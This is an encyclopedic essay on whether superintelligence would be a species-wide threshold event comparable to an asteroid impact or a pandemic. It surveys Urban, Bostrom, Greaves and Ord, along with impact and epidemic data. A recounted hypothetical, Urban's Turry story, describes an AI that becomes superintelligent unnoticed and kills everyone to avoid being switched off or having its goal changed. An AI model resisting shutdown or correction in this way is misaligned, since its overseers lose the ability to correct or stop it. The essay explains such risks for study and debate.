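# Technological tripwires: whether superintelligence would be a threshold event for humanity, like a pandemic or an asteroid impact

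## Where the tripwire claim comes from and what it says

A technological tripwire is a level of technology that triggers a threshold event once someone reaches it. A threshold event happens within a short time and permanently changes which futures are open to the whole human species. The usual candidate for a tripwire is superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built such a system. Writers who discuss its arrival often compare it to asteroid impacts, pandemics and nuclear war, but they mean quite different things by the comparison. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, made the comparison while arguing that superintelligence gets too much attention.

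The image of the tripwire comes from "The AI Revolution: Our Immortality or Extinction", a 2015 essay by the blogger Tim Urban on his site Wait But Why. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) guessed that by May of that year the essay was among the most widely read introductions to the subject. Muehlhauser, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, agreed with the essay in general but corrected many of its details. Urban is a populariser who often reports other people's thinking, so it takes some care to tell which ideas are his.

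People who write AI safety policies also use the term "tripwire," but they mean a capability, named in advance, whose appearance should trigger protective measures. Such a tripwire should give warning before the damage, whereas Urban's marks the point at which the damage, or the rescue, begins.

### The balance beam

Urban pictures every species walking along a balance beam, with extinction on one side. Species stay on the beam for a while and then fall, and he says 99.9% of them already have. Another species, "some gust of nature's wind" or an asteroid can knock a species off. On this view, a species that only keeps its balance will eventually meet a shock it cannot survive.

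The other side is what he calls "species immortality", a condition in which humanity can no longer go extinct. He conflates a species that never dies out with individual people who never age, and gives the second idea many more pages. The beam analogy requires only the first. Neither implies the other, since a species of mortals could last indefinitely, and people who never age could still all die in one catastrophe.

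No species has landed on the far side yet, and Urban's explanation is that nothing on Earth has been intelligent enough to find the way there. He suggests, as a "maybe", that evolution raises intelligence slowly, over hundreds of millions of years, until some species is clever enough to build a superintelligence. In this account, that level of intelligence is the tripwire, and reaching it triggers a worldwide upheaval that settles the future of all living things.

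The theory behind the tripwire claim comes from Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* Urban cites throughout. Urban names no source for the tripwire itself, but he credits Bostrom with the ideas that extinction is an attractor state, a condition that species tend to end in and do not leave, and that permanent safety is one too.

Later in the essay, Urban lists what could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential). The natural causes he lists are a large asteroid, a change in the atmosphere that makes the air unbreathable, and a fatal virus or bacterium that sweeps the world. He largely sets these aside, citing Bostrom's argument that natural causes did not wipe out humanity in its first 100,000 years and so are unlikely to do it in the next hundred. Bostrom worries more about inventions, and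 compares inventing to drawing marbles from an urn. Most marbles are white and do good or no harm. A few are red, like nuclear weapons, which do great harm but don't cause extinction. A black marble would cause extinction, and superintelligence is Bostrom's strongest candidate for one. Urban therefore uses the asteroid and the pandemic mostly for contrast, as examples of a fall from the beam, and he thinks the next fall will probably have another cause.

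From all this he draws two numbered claims, which in paraphrase are:

1. Superintelligence makes the safe side of the beam reachable for the first time.
2. The impact of superintelligence will be so great that it will probably knock humanity off the beam, to one side or the other.

Urban presents the two claims as a pair, but neither follows from the other, and only claim 2 makes superintelligence a tripwire. Claim 1 is about what is possible, so it would hold even if humanity built the machine, never found the way to permanent safety and survived at risk of extinction for another thousand years. Claim 2 is about what is likely. A pessimist who thinks superintelligence could lead to extinction but not to permanent safety could accept claim 2 while rejecting claim 1.

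Each claim has less support than the essay suggests. For claim 1, Urban relies on Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both think a superintelligence could cure ageing and most other ills. Urban reports with surprise that even Kurzweil's critics grant this is possible. Muehlhauser replied that Urban had been reading futurists. He thought most AI scientists would say such things obviously cannot happen, though he himself agreed with Bostrom and Kurzweil.

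To support claim 2, Urban cites a 2013 survey of AI experts by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. The average respondent gave a 52% chance that human-level AI would turn out good or extremely good for humanity, 31% that it would turn out bad or extremely bad, and 17% that it would be roughly neutral. Urban concludes that the experts expect something huge. But an outcome that is merely good or bad need not be permanent, and only a permanent one counts as leaving the beam. The question was also about human-level AI, as Urban notes, and he supposes that the neutral share would shrink if someone asked about superintelligence.

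### AGI, superintelligence and misalignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Narrow AI, by contrast, does only a specific task, such as playing chess. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) includes AI development among the tasks an AGI can do. This matters because a machine that can do AI research can help build its successor, which can help build the next. Rapid progress of this kind is called an intelligence explosion, and it is the usual reason for expecting superintelligence to follow AGI quickly.

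Urban writes that "AGI isn't the tripwire, ASI is", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He distinguishes a machine that thinks as a human does but much faster from one that thinks better, and he is concerned with the second. In his example, a chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster still couldn't assemble an intricate model with a set of tools, because its brain lacks the faculties for the job. He expects humans to be similarly limited compared with a superintelligence. The definition compares a superintelligence with the best individual human, so a machine could meet it without being able to outdo all of humanity working together.

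Urban dated the tripwire to about 2060. He started from the Müller and Bostrom survey, whose median respondent gave an even chance of AGI by 2040, and added twenty years for the step to superintelligence. The twenty years are his own guess, chosen to fall between two median answers in the survey, which gave a 10% chance that the step would take two years or less and a 75% chance that it would take thirty or less. Muehlhauser would have used only the answers of the most-cited AI scientists in the survey, whose median date for AGI was 2050.

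An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its makers meant it to have. It need not be malicious or conscious. Urban explains this with a story about Turry, a machine that a small company builds to write sales notes by hand. Its goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as fast as it can, and to keep improving. It gets better at improving itself, becomes superintelligent without the engineers noticing, and kills everyone. It does this because people might switch it off or change its goal, either of which would mean fewer notes, and because their bodies contain atoms it can use. Turry has the same goal throughout the story but becomes far more capable of pursuing it.

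Muehlhauser made two corrections that matter for the tripwire. Urban had first written that Turry started out friendly and turned unfriendly. Muehlhauser pointed out that, in the usual terminology, a system like that was unfriendly all along and was merely too weak to do harm. If he is right, misalignment can go unnoticed until a system crosses the tripwire. His other correction, that most AI programs of the time pursued no overall goal, weakens the story. Apple's Siri, as far as he could tell, followed a long list of rules. He did expect goals to matter more as systems became more autonomous, because nobody can write a rule for every situation.

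A machine can end up with the wrong goals in more than one way. In DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first describes a malicious person giving the orders, which is misuse rather than misalignment, though either could kill people. He also describes people specifying a goal badly, so that the machine misunderstands what they asked for. Finally, a machine may adopt subgoals that help it reach its target but do too much harm, as in Turry's case.

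### Three claims in one comparison

Someone who says superintelligence is "like an asteroid" may mean that it would do as much harm, that governments should treat it as equally urgent, or that it would be the same kind of event. A person can believe any of these claims without the others, and the best-known comparisons differ in which claims they include.

Acemoglu (2021), in *Artificial superintelligence beyond our control poses great risk*, compares superintelligence to an asteroid impact only in the scale of harm. He begins with the asteroid, about 10 kilometres across, that struck what is now Chicxulub in Mexico and ended the age of the dinosaurs. A similar impact today, he writes, would wipe out most species and human civilisation as we know it. He uses this example to introduce what the philosopher Toby Ord calls natural existential risk, then turns to the human-made risks that worry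 Ord more. Ord ranks a superintelligence beyond human control first among them, giving it a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's prospects within a century, compared with one in a million for asteroids and comets.

He also does not think that the size of the harm settles what to do about it. He reads Ord as ranking the reduction of existential risk above every other aim, whatever the sacrifice, and answers with a thought experiment: if enslaving most of humanity for several centuries made extinction much less likely, Ord's ranking would require it. He thought superintelligence was unlikely to emerge soon and even less likely to destroy civilisation. Because public attention is limited, he wanted it focused on job losses, surveillance and misinformation. The *Khaleej Times* ran this column under a headline that warned of superintelligence, but another newspaper ran a fuller text as *The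 right way to worry*, which is much closer to what he meant.

The most famous comparison concerns priority. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which says that preventing extinction by AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and ...". Its signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not mention asteroids, or claim that the three dangers are equally large or work in the same way. A government can reasonably give two risks the same priority when one is more likely and the other would do more harm.

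That reading was lost on the first day. The Center itself headed the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) with the words "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* repeated the change. In the release, however, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave reasons about policy. He argued that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, so institutions for AI should be in place early, and that countries had cooperated to reduce the danger of nuclear war, so they could make the same effort again. The Center wrote in its *Statement on AI Risk* that one purpose was to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A single sentence can show that, but it has no room for an argument that the risks are real.

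Tegmark's article, from the month before, uses an asteroid analogy to argue that AI risk should be a priority. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, and half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, one would expect a deflection mission. Tegmark cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds, and complains that the response has been denial, mockery and resignation. He answers the objection that such talk distracts from present harms by saying that nobody would hush up a real asteroid because it distracted from climate change. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* criticizes a similar inference in a different column by Acemoglu, arguing that AI's present harms are no evidence that it will be harmless later.

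Both replies work against anyone who argues from present harms alone, but they do not answer the 2021 column, where Acemoglu also denies that the asteroid is on its way. The dispute over priority depends largely on that estimate, which he made before the release of ChatGPT, and on whether attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Acemoglu has not changed his view much on the second point. In *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong* (2024), he still held that the safety debate focuses on the wrong issues and that the question to ask is who controls the technology. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Lajoie and Sridhar likewise object to the focus on a rogue superintelligence.

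Urban's claim is about what kind of event superintelligence would be. On his balance beam, an asteroid and a superintelligence can both end humanity's balancing act permanently and for everyone. But an asteroid can push humanity off only one side of the beam, while a superintelligence might push it off either side. Tegmark agrees that an aligned superintelligence could bring enormous benefits, which no one expects from an asteroid impact. Superintelligence also differs from an asteroid in that people have to build it. A guest in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) said that history does not bear out the idea that profitable and powerful technologies inevitably get built.

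Scientists can also explain how the Chicxulub impact killed: dust and aerosols blocked the sun for years, photosynthesis failed and temperatures fell. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* complains that the warnings of 2023 contain no specific pathway to extinction, only a general alarm on which nobody can act. Tegmark answers that the victims of a more intelligent species should not expect to foresee the pathway. Humans wiped out the West African black rhino without hating it, because they had other uses for its habitat and horns, and the rhinos could not have predicted this. This is a reasonable explanation of why the warnings might lack a pathway, but it would apply equally if no pathway existed, so it is not evidence that one does.

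What would make an event a threshold for a whole species, and do asteroid impacts and pandemics meet that standard? Has any invention met it? Would a superintelligence take control of the future away from humans, and if so, would that happen over days or decades? Are extinction and permanent safety the only possible outcomes? How likely is each of these events, how much warning would people have, and what could they do with it?

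## What makes an event a threshold for a whole species

"Threshold event" has no standard definition. Philosophers who study threats to humanity's future write about existential risks and existential catastrophes instead, and they have spent more than twenty years arguing over what those terms should cover. Their arguments supply most of what a working definition needs. On that definition, a threshold event meets four conditions:

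1. Scope: it affects the whole human species.
2. Permanence: nobody can undo it.
3. Magnitude: it greatly changes the range or the value of the futures open to those it affects.
4. Date: it happens within a short period, so that one generation could live through all of it.

One generation is an arbitrary limit, but any limit would be.

Each condition excludes something that meets the other three. The genocide of a single people is permanent and can destroy that people's whole future within a few years, but it fails on scope. A tyranny that ruled the world for ten years and then collapsed would fail on permanence. The extinction of one beetle species is permanent and leaves everyone born afterwards in a world without that beetle, but it fails on magnitude because it makes almost no difference to what humanity can do. If a civilisation irreversibly lost everything it valued over many thousands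 of years, the loss would fail only on date.

### Bostrom's grid

All four of those cases come from Nick Bostrom, who gave the field much of its vocabulary. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrived at this by sorting risks by scope, meaning how many people are in danger, and by intensity, meaning how badly each of them would suffer. People can recover from an endurable disaster, or at least find ways to cope. A terminal one kills them or cripples them for good. The grid in *Existential Risks* has six cells, and existential risks occupy the corner where scope and intensity are both greatest:

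| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom left a third measure, probability, off the grid. How likely a disaster is does not affect what kind it is.

The word "terminal" combines permanence with magnitude. Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* partly separated them by extending the scale of scope through time, so that it ran from one person to everyone alive, then to many generations, and finally to all or almost all future generations. An existential risk had to reach that last level and be "crushing", meaning that it kills people or ruins their lives. A world tyranny could be crushing but too short-lived to be existential.

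Both versions of the grid cover scope, permanence and magnitude, but not date. Bostrom did sort existential disasters partly by speed in the 2002 paper, where a "bang" is a fairly sudden extinction and a "whimper" is a gradual and irrevocable loss of what a civilisation values. He counts a whimper as an existential disaster, but it is too slow to be a threshold event.

### From extinction to expected value

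The vaguest word in Bostrom's definition is "potential". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves looks for a more exact definition, and most of the difficulties she finds also affect the four conditions. She begins with the simplest candidate, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species.

That definition is too broad. Humanity must end eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, and an end that comes as late as physics permits is not a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. *Homo sapiens* would also disappear if it evolved into, or was replaced by, another species with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling. Greaves doesn't think that would be bad in itself. She therefore changes the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that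 originated on Earth.

The amended version is too narrow, because humanity could survive and still lose most of what made its future worth having. Greaves gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and its descendants never rebuild an advanced civilisation. Her other examples are a permanent world tyranny under which most people live badly, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can only ever support far fewer people.

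There is also some dispute over whether extinction would be bad at all. Philosophers who give strong priority to preventing suffering may doubt it, as may those who weigh the harm humans do to other animals. Greaves sets this dispute aside and assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, so that she can use it as a benchmark for other disasters. Classifying extinction as a threshold event doesn't require that assumption, because extinction changes which futures are possible regardless of their value.

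Greaves next considers defining an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. People could never be certain that such an event had happened, because they would have to know how the future turned out. The definition would also make helping a stranger across the road an existential catastrophe if the small delay changed which people were later born and one of them, a century on, set up a permanent tyranny. Greaves calls that result "arguably a little strange" and does not think it refutes the definition, but it is a reason to judge events by what people could expect of them.

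The expected value of the future is the average value of all the ways it could go, with each weighted by its probability. Greaves compares the drop in expected value that an event causes with the drop that immediate, painless extinction would cause. In simplified notation, an event is an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(after the event) > α × [E(before) − E(after extinction)]

where α is a large fraction. She suggests 90%, but says 50% would also be reasonable.

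One of her test cases is a world dictatorship that has a 1% chance of ever being overthrown. As an invented example, a free future might be worth 100, a future under the dictatorship 5, and extinction 0. If humanity was certain of a free future before the takeover, its expected value falls from 100 to 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. That loss is 94% of the loss from extinction, so the takeover is a catastrophe even if α is 90%.

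The dictatorship case also causes trouble for definitions based on potential. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship destroys nothing, because a free future remains possible. Greaves adds that no future ever becomes impossible, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle bring back an extinct humanity atom by atom. Alternatively, potential could mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. But that version wrongly excludes disasters like a lasting dictatorship, which is dangerous because nobody expects people to act that well under it. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is the same thing as expected value.

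Her argument also limits what the four conditions can mean. An "open" future has to be one with a reasonable chance of coming about, and a "permanent" change has to be one that is very unlikely to be reversed. If "open" meant only that a future is not impossible, and "permanent" meant that a change has no chance of being reversed, no event could be a threshold event. Openness and permanence are then matters of degree, and people can disagree about borderline cases.

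Expected value has its own problem, because probabilities also change when people merely learn something. Greaves imagines a dictatorship whose leaders have secretly used AI to make their rule permanent. A resistance movement reasonably hopes to win until the public discovers the truth. The expected value of the future then collapses, so on a simple reading the discovery is the catastrophe, even though the takeover did the damage years earlier. Greaves's remedy is an operation called counterfactual imaging, which roughly means counting what an event would cause and ignoring what it is evidence for. The discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe because it did not cause the regime to become permanent.

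Past catastrophes are still a problem, because once everyone knows about a takeover, their probabilities already reflect it, and anyone who assesses it then will find no further loss. Greaves replies that one can ask whether it was a catastrophe at the time, using the evidence people had before it happened. Using objective chances would also avoid the problem, since a regime can be almost certain to last whether or not anyone knows it. But chances depend on the level at which one describes the world, and it is unclear whether psychology, social science or some other theory should supply them. Greaves leans towards using evidence but doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

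Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent, as a condition separate from its magnitude. She supports this with an admittedly unrealistic example in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in this century, all of whom live in torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as large as the loss from extinction, but it is temporary.

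### Good thresholds and open ones

Unlike an existential catastrophe, which is bad by definition, a threshold event can be good. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, proposed an expected-value definition of existential catastrophe before Greaves did, and they also defined its opposite. They called an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They thought the origin of life was probably one, and the rise of intelligence perhaps another. Both came too early to be threshold events for humanity, and the rise of intelligence was also too slow. Greaves lists some that might still come, including the settlement of space and "friendly" advanced AI.

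A threshold event can also leave the outcome undecided. Suppose humanity is almost certain of a middling future worth 50, and then something happens that leaves an even chance of a future worth 100 or one worth nothing. The expected value is still 50, so the event is neither a catastrophe nor a eucatastrophe, but it is a threshold because it permanently rules out the middling future. Urban's balance-beam claim about superintelligence describes such an event. Cases like this are also why the magnitude condition mentions the range of futures as well as their value.

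Calling superintelligence a threshold event does not imply that it would be a disaster, or even that it would probably do more harm than good. Someone can also expect an existential catastrophe without expecting a threshold event, if they think humanity will lose its future slowly.

### A war, a slow revolution and a tyranny

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he believed most people think the opposite. In the passage Bostrom quotes, Parfit points out that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a single day, only a fraction of a second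 would have passed so far.

A war that kills everyone meets all four conditions. A war that kills 99% of people meets those of scope and date, but whether it meets the condition of permanence depends on the roughly eighty million survivors. Bostrom thinks civilisation might be expected to recover even from a complete collapse, and writes that anyone who predicts otherwise needs to explain why. His 2002 paper offers one possible reason, that modern society may have used up the coal, oil and minerals that a primitive society could most easily reach. But surviving records of modern technology would help people to rebuild. If they did, the war would be a global catastrophe, meaning a worldwide disaster from which humanity can recover. The survivors might not know for centuries whether the collapse was permanent.

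Parfit was right about what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked members of the public a version of his question, replacing the 99% war with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. They counted only participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. Of the 213 British participants who did so, 23% thought the greater difference was between 80% dying and everyone dying. The figure was 50% in a group asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% in a group told that the survivors' descendants would have a long and extremely good future. An American sample showed the same pattern with lower figures of 19%, 39% and 67%.

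The answer depends a good deal on whether people have the future in mind and how good they expect it to be. This is consistent with the permanence condition, because a person can think that losing 80% of humanity is almost as bad as losing everyone and still agree that recovery is possible only if some people survive.

The rise of farming is a harder case, because it changed humanity's prospects as much as almost anything has. It began more than ten thousand years ago, arose independently in several regions, and took thousands of years to replace hunting and gathering across most of the world. It made cities, states and writing possible. Humanity as a whole could not go back, because farming came to support far more people than wild food could. Farming therefore meets the conditions of scope, permanence and magnitude, but it is far from meeting the condition of date, because it happened so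 gradually.

The comparison with asteroids and pandemics concerns events that people could see coming as a single danger and try to prevent. Nobody could have seen the rise of farming that way. Although a few thousand years is short for a species about 300,000 years old, it spans hundreds of generations, and each saw only a little of the change. The date condition therefore identifies a kind of event and does not measure how much the event matters. A slow change can also begin with a quick one. Bostrom suggests that choices made in the near term might commit humanity to a "whimper", a decline that takes ages to play out. If so, the choice could be a threshold event even though the decline would not be.

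A permanent world tyranny meets all four conditions, even if nobody dies when it takes power. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and Ord, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone starves. They date the existential catastrophe to the takeover, since after that it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity. The date condition therefore depends on when the better futures become impossible, which can be long before people die.

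They also consider a regime that leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. Under Bostrom's definition, it is unclear whether the takeover counts as a catastrophe, and either answer sounds wrong. People should try to prevent such a takeover, but if humanity escapes, the loss was not permanent. Under their own definition, the takeover is a catastrophe and the escape is a eucatastrophe. If humanity instead loses its chance of escape, that is a second catastrophe.

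The most workable way to judge whether a threshold event is permanent is to make a forecast from the evidence available at the time. By this standard, a regime with a 1% chance of falling counts as permanent, but one with a 50% chance does not. The drawback is that a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong, so people might correctly call a takeover a threshold event and later see it reversed.

### Whether the bar is too high

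The two world wars, the transatlantic slave trade and the Black Death were not threshold events under these four conditions. Some critics find such conclusions callous. In *Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) make this criticism of Bostrom's 2002 definition, and it applies equally to the four conditions. They quote his remark that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". They also object to a graph of world population in his 2013 article, whose caption notes that the Holocaust and the world wars scarcely register.

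Their main argument is that genocide is more than a local matter, because its perpetrators want to remake the human condition by removing some ways of being human from the Earth. They argue that this already fits Bostrom's description of a permanent limit on humanity's potential. They also cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others now dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and the disintegration of their cultures. They argue that a field that treats the present danger as unprecedented plays down that history and what the survivors learned from it. Finally, they object that an event meeting Bostrom's standard would leave nobody alive to confirm it.

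The last complaint is mistaken, since a permanent tyranny would leave billions of witnesses. The argument about genocide is stronger. All of humanity loses something when a people and its language disappear, so the test for a species-wide threshold is whether the loss greatly changes the futures open to everyone else. Past genocides do not seem to have done so, but that is a judgement about magnitude, and Schuster and Woods can fairly ask who gets to make it.

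Bostrom anticipated part of the charge of belittling the victims in 2002, when he wrote that calling a risk endurable does not mean calling it acceptable or minor. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, he wrote, would be extremely horrible and could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković use a broader term, "global catastrophic risk", for anything that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this usage with the narrower one.

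This reply would be enough if Bostrom had only been classifying disasters, but in 2013 he also suggested that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more, in expected value, than saving a billion lives. Schuster and Woods's criticism applies to anyone who accepts that, because they are using the category to decide whose deaths should come first. But the suggestion depends on further premises, such as that a possible future life counts for as much as a present one and that the values of lives can be added together. None of the four conditions includes those premises, so a person can accept all four conditions and still put today's disasters first.

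Many people seem to combine the two views in this way. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66% to 70% of respondents in their American and Chinese surveys thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. But when one of the American groups ranked eight public issues by importance, reducing extinction risk came sixth, after healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

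## Asteroid impacts and pandemics measured against the definition

The Chicxulub asteroid, which was 10 to 15 kilometres across, struck what is now Mexico about 66 million years ago, and roughly 75% of all species died out. *Earth's Impact Events Through Geologic Time*, a catalogue, calls this the only convincing case so far of an impact that triggered a mass extinction. It predates humans, so it was not a threshold event for humanity, but it is the best evidence on whether a similar impact today would meet the conditions of scope, permanence, magnitude and date. The evidence for pandemics is more direct, because people have lived through many of them and historians can estimate the death tolls.

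### How the Chicxulub impact killed

The Chicxulub impact did its damage in stages. It caused an earthquake of roughly magnitude 10.5, which set off a large tsunami and made the water in lakes and lagoons surge. *Seasonal calibration of the end-cretaceous Chicxulub impact event* cites evidence of such surges in North Dakota, about 3,000 kilometres away. Hot debris fell around the world, heating the atmosphere and starting widespread wildfires. Dust then blocked the sunlight, and an "impact winter" set in almost at once, followed by a slower greenhouse warming.

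The darkness reached even animals on the other side of the planet, which could survive the earthquake and the waves. Without enough light, plants and plankton stop growing, and the animals that eat them starve, followed by their predators. Most researchers therefore think that the years of cold and darkness killed far more species than the blast did.

Scientists disagree about what blocked the sunlight after the impact. It may have been sulphur from the vaporised rock, which forms a haze high in the atmosphere. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* uses measurements from the crater and from debris elsewhere to estimate that the impact released about 67 billion tonnes of sulphur, give or take 39 billion. Earlier estimates were about five times higher, so the winter may have been milder than scientists had thought. Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (2016), in *Global climate change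 driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, argued that the sulphur haze would not have made the Earth dark, and that soot from oil-rich rock at the impact site did most of the harm. They concluded that the soot caused severe cold at middle and high latitudes, and drought with milder cooling nearer the equator.

*Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* argues that the location of the impact mattered as well as its size, and that a mass extinction was an unlikely result. If this is right, another asteroid of the same size would probably do less damage, because most places have less oil in the rock.

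The climate before the impact may matter too. *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth* reports simulations in which an impact of this scale puts 200 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere. The whole planet froze over when the simulation started from the climate of the last ice age, but not when it started from the preindustrial climate, which was cooler than today's.

### How often large asteroids strike

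Asteroids more than 1 kilometre across hit the Earth about once every 640,000 years, according to *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a statistical model that corrects for the asteroids telescopes miss. In *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021) estimate that asteroids over 10 kilometres hit once every 250 to 500 million years. They made three copies of each of the 42,721 known asteroids over 5 kilometres in the main belt, between Mars and Jupiter, gave the copies slightly different drifts, and simulated their orbits for a billion years.

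Many earlier studies had expected about seven impacts of that size in a billion years, while simulations of the asteroid belt had produced one at most. Nesvorný and Roig (2017), in *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids*, traced most of the gap to the higher estimates' assumption that a large asteroid near the Earth was as likely to hit it as a small one. Large asteroids leave the main belt by different routes and end up on different orbits, so each is only about half as likely as a small one to hit the Earth. There are also two of them near the Earth now, when the long-term average is about one. Because so few bodies of this size come near the Earth at any time, estimates of how often they hit it could still easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

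The impact of an asteroid several kilometres wide need not cause a mass extinction. Nesvorný and colleagues estimate that 16 to 32 asteroids over 5 kilometres wide hit the Earth every billion years, which implies between 9 and 17 impacts in the past 541 million years. Palaeontologists count 18 mass extinctions in that time, but only one has a convincing link to an impact, the one at Chicxulub. Erosion and the movement of the Earth's crust destroy craters, so some of the evidence has surely gone, but it still seems likely that most of these impacts did not cause a mass extinction.

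Smaller asteroids can cause worldwide but temporary damage. *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions* simulates the impact of an asteroid about half a kilometre across, like Bennu. In the simulation, plant growth falls by up to 36% on land and 25% in the oceans, and recovers on land within about two years. Two years of failing harvests could kill a great many people, which would be a global catastrophe but not a threshold event.

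### Whether anyone would survive a 10-kilometre impact

Experts disagree about whether humans could survive another impact as large as Chicxulub. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) reports Toby Ord's view that humanity might survive but that the risk of extinction would be high. *Don't Forget To Look Up* (2022) calls an asteroid of that size a "planet killer" with "truly existential consequences", but it starts from this premise and asks whether people could stop one discovered six months before impact.

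Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, thinks that some places would remain safe if a 10-kilometre asteroid hit. He uses 100 kilometres as the size that threatens extinction because an asteroid that large would leave nowhere safe, even under the sea. It would carry about a thousand times as much energy as a 10-kilometre one, enough to kill everything on the surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans. Salotti puts the chance of such an impact at between 3% and 30% over the next billion years. But a smaller impact could also kill everyone if people in the places that were still habitable couldn't find enough to eat.

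Food is probably the main uncertainty. Unlike the dinosaurs, humans can store and transport food and burn fuel to keep warm, and the species would continue even if only a few thousand people lived through the dark years. But those survivors would have to manage without harvests, trade or a working government. Researchers cannot test a model of this directly, so they have to rely on past impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear weapons tests, as Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*.

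A 10-kilometre impact would clearly meet the conditions of scope and date, since it would affect everyone within a few years. As with Parfit's 99% war, whether it met the rest of the definition would depend on whether anyone survived and could rebuild. Ord's view seems more reasonable than confidence either way, because survival would depend on preparations that nobody has made.

### The worst epidemics on record

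The death tolls of past epidemics are hard to compare because they refer to different populations.

| Epidemic | Population | Share that died |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 14th century | Europe | 30–50% |
| Epidemics after 1492 | Indigenous peoples of the Americas | About 90% |
| Influenza, 1918 | The world | 1–5% |
| COVID-19, 2020–21 | The world | About 0.2% |

The figure for the Black Death comes from Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, and the figures for the Americas and 1918 come from ÓhÉigeartaigh's review. The 1918 range is so wide because estimates of the toll run from 17.4 million to 100 million deaths. The COVID-19 figure uses the World Health Organization's estimate of about 15 million excess deaths, or deaths beyond those expected in normal years. In the Americas, war, forced labour and hunger made the epidemics deadlier, so the 90% figure does not measure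 the effect of disease alone.

The 1918 influenza and COVID-19 both reached most of the world within a few years, so they meet the conditions of scope and date. They do not meet the conditions of permanence and magnitude, because the world's population soon passed its earlier level and no large part of humanity's future was lost. The Black Death killed a far larger share of the people it reached, but Europe's population recovered within a few centuries.

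The epidemics in the Americas come closer to meeting the definition. They permanently destroyed most of the future that many peoples could have had. They also changed the rest of the world by making it much easier for European states to take over two continents. This arguably changed humanity's future enough to meet the condition of magnitude, and it is hard to prove otherwise. But the dying went on for more than a century as one disease followed another, so the epidemics as a whole fail the condition of date, and no single outbreak transformed the prospects of the whole species. On the evidence so far, no pandemic has been a threshold event for humanity.

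### What limits a pathogen

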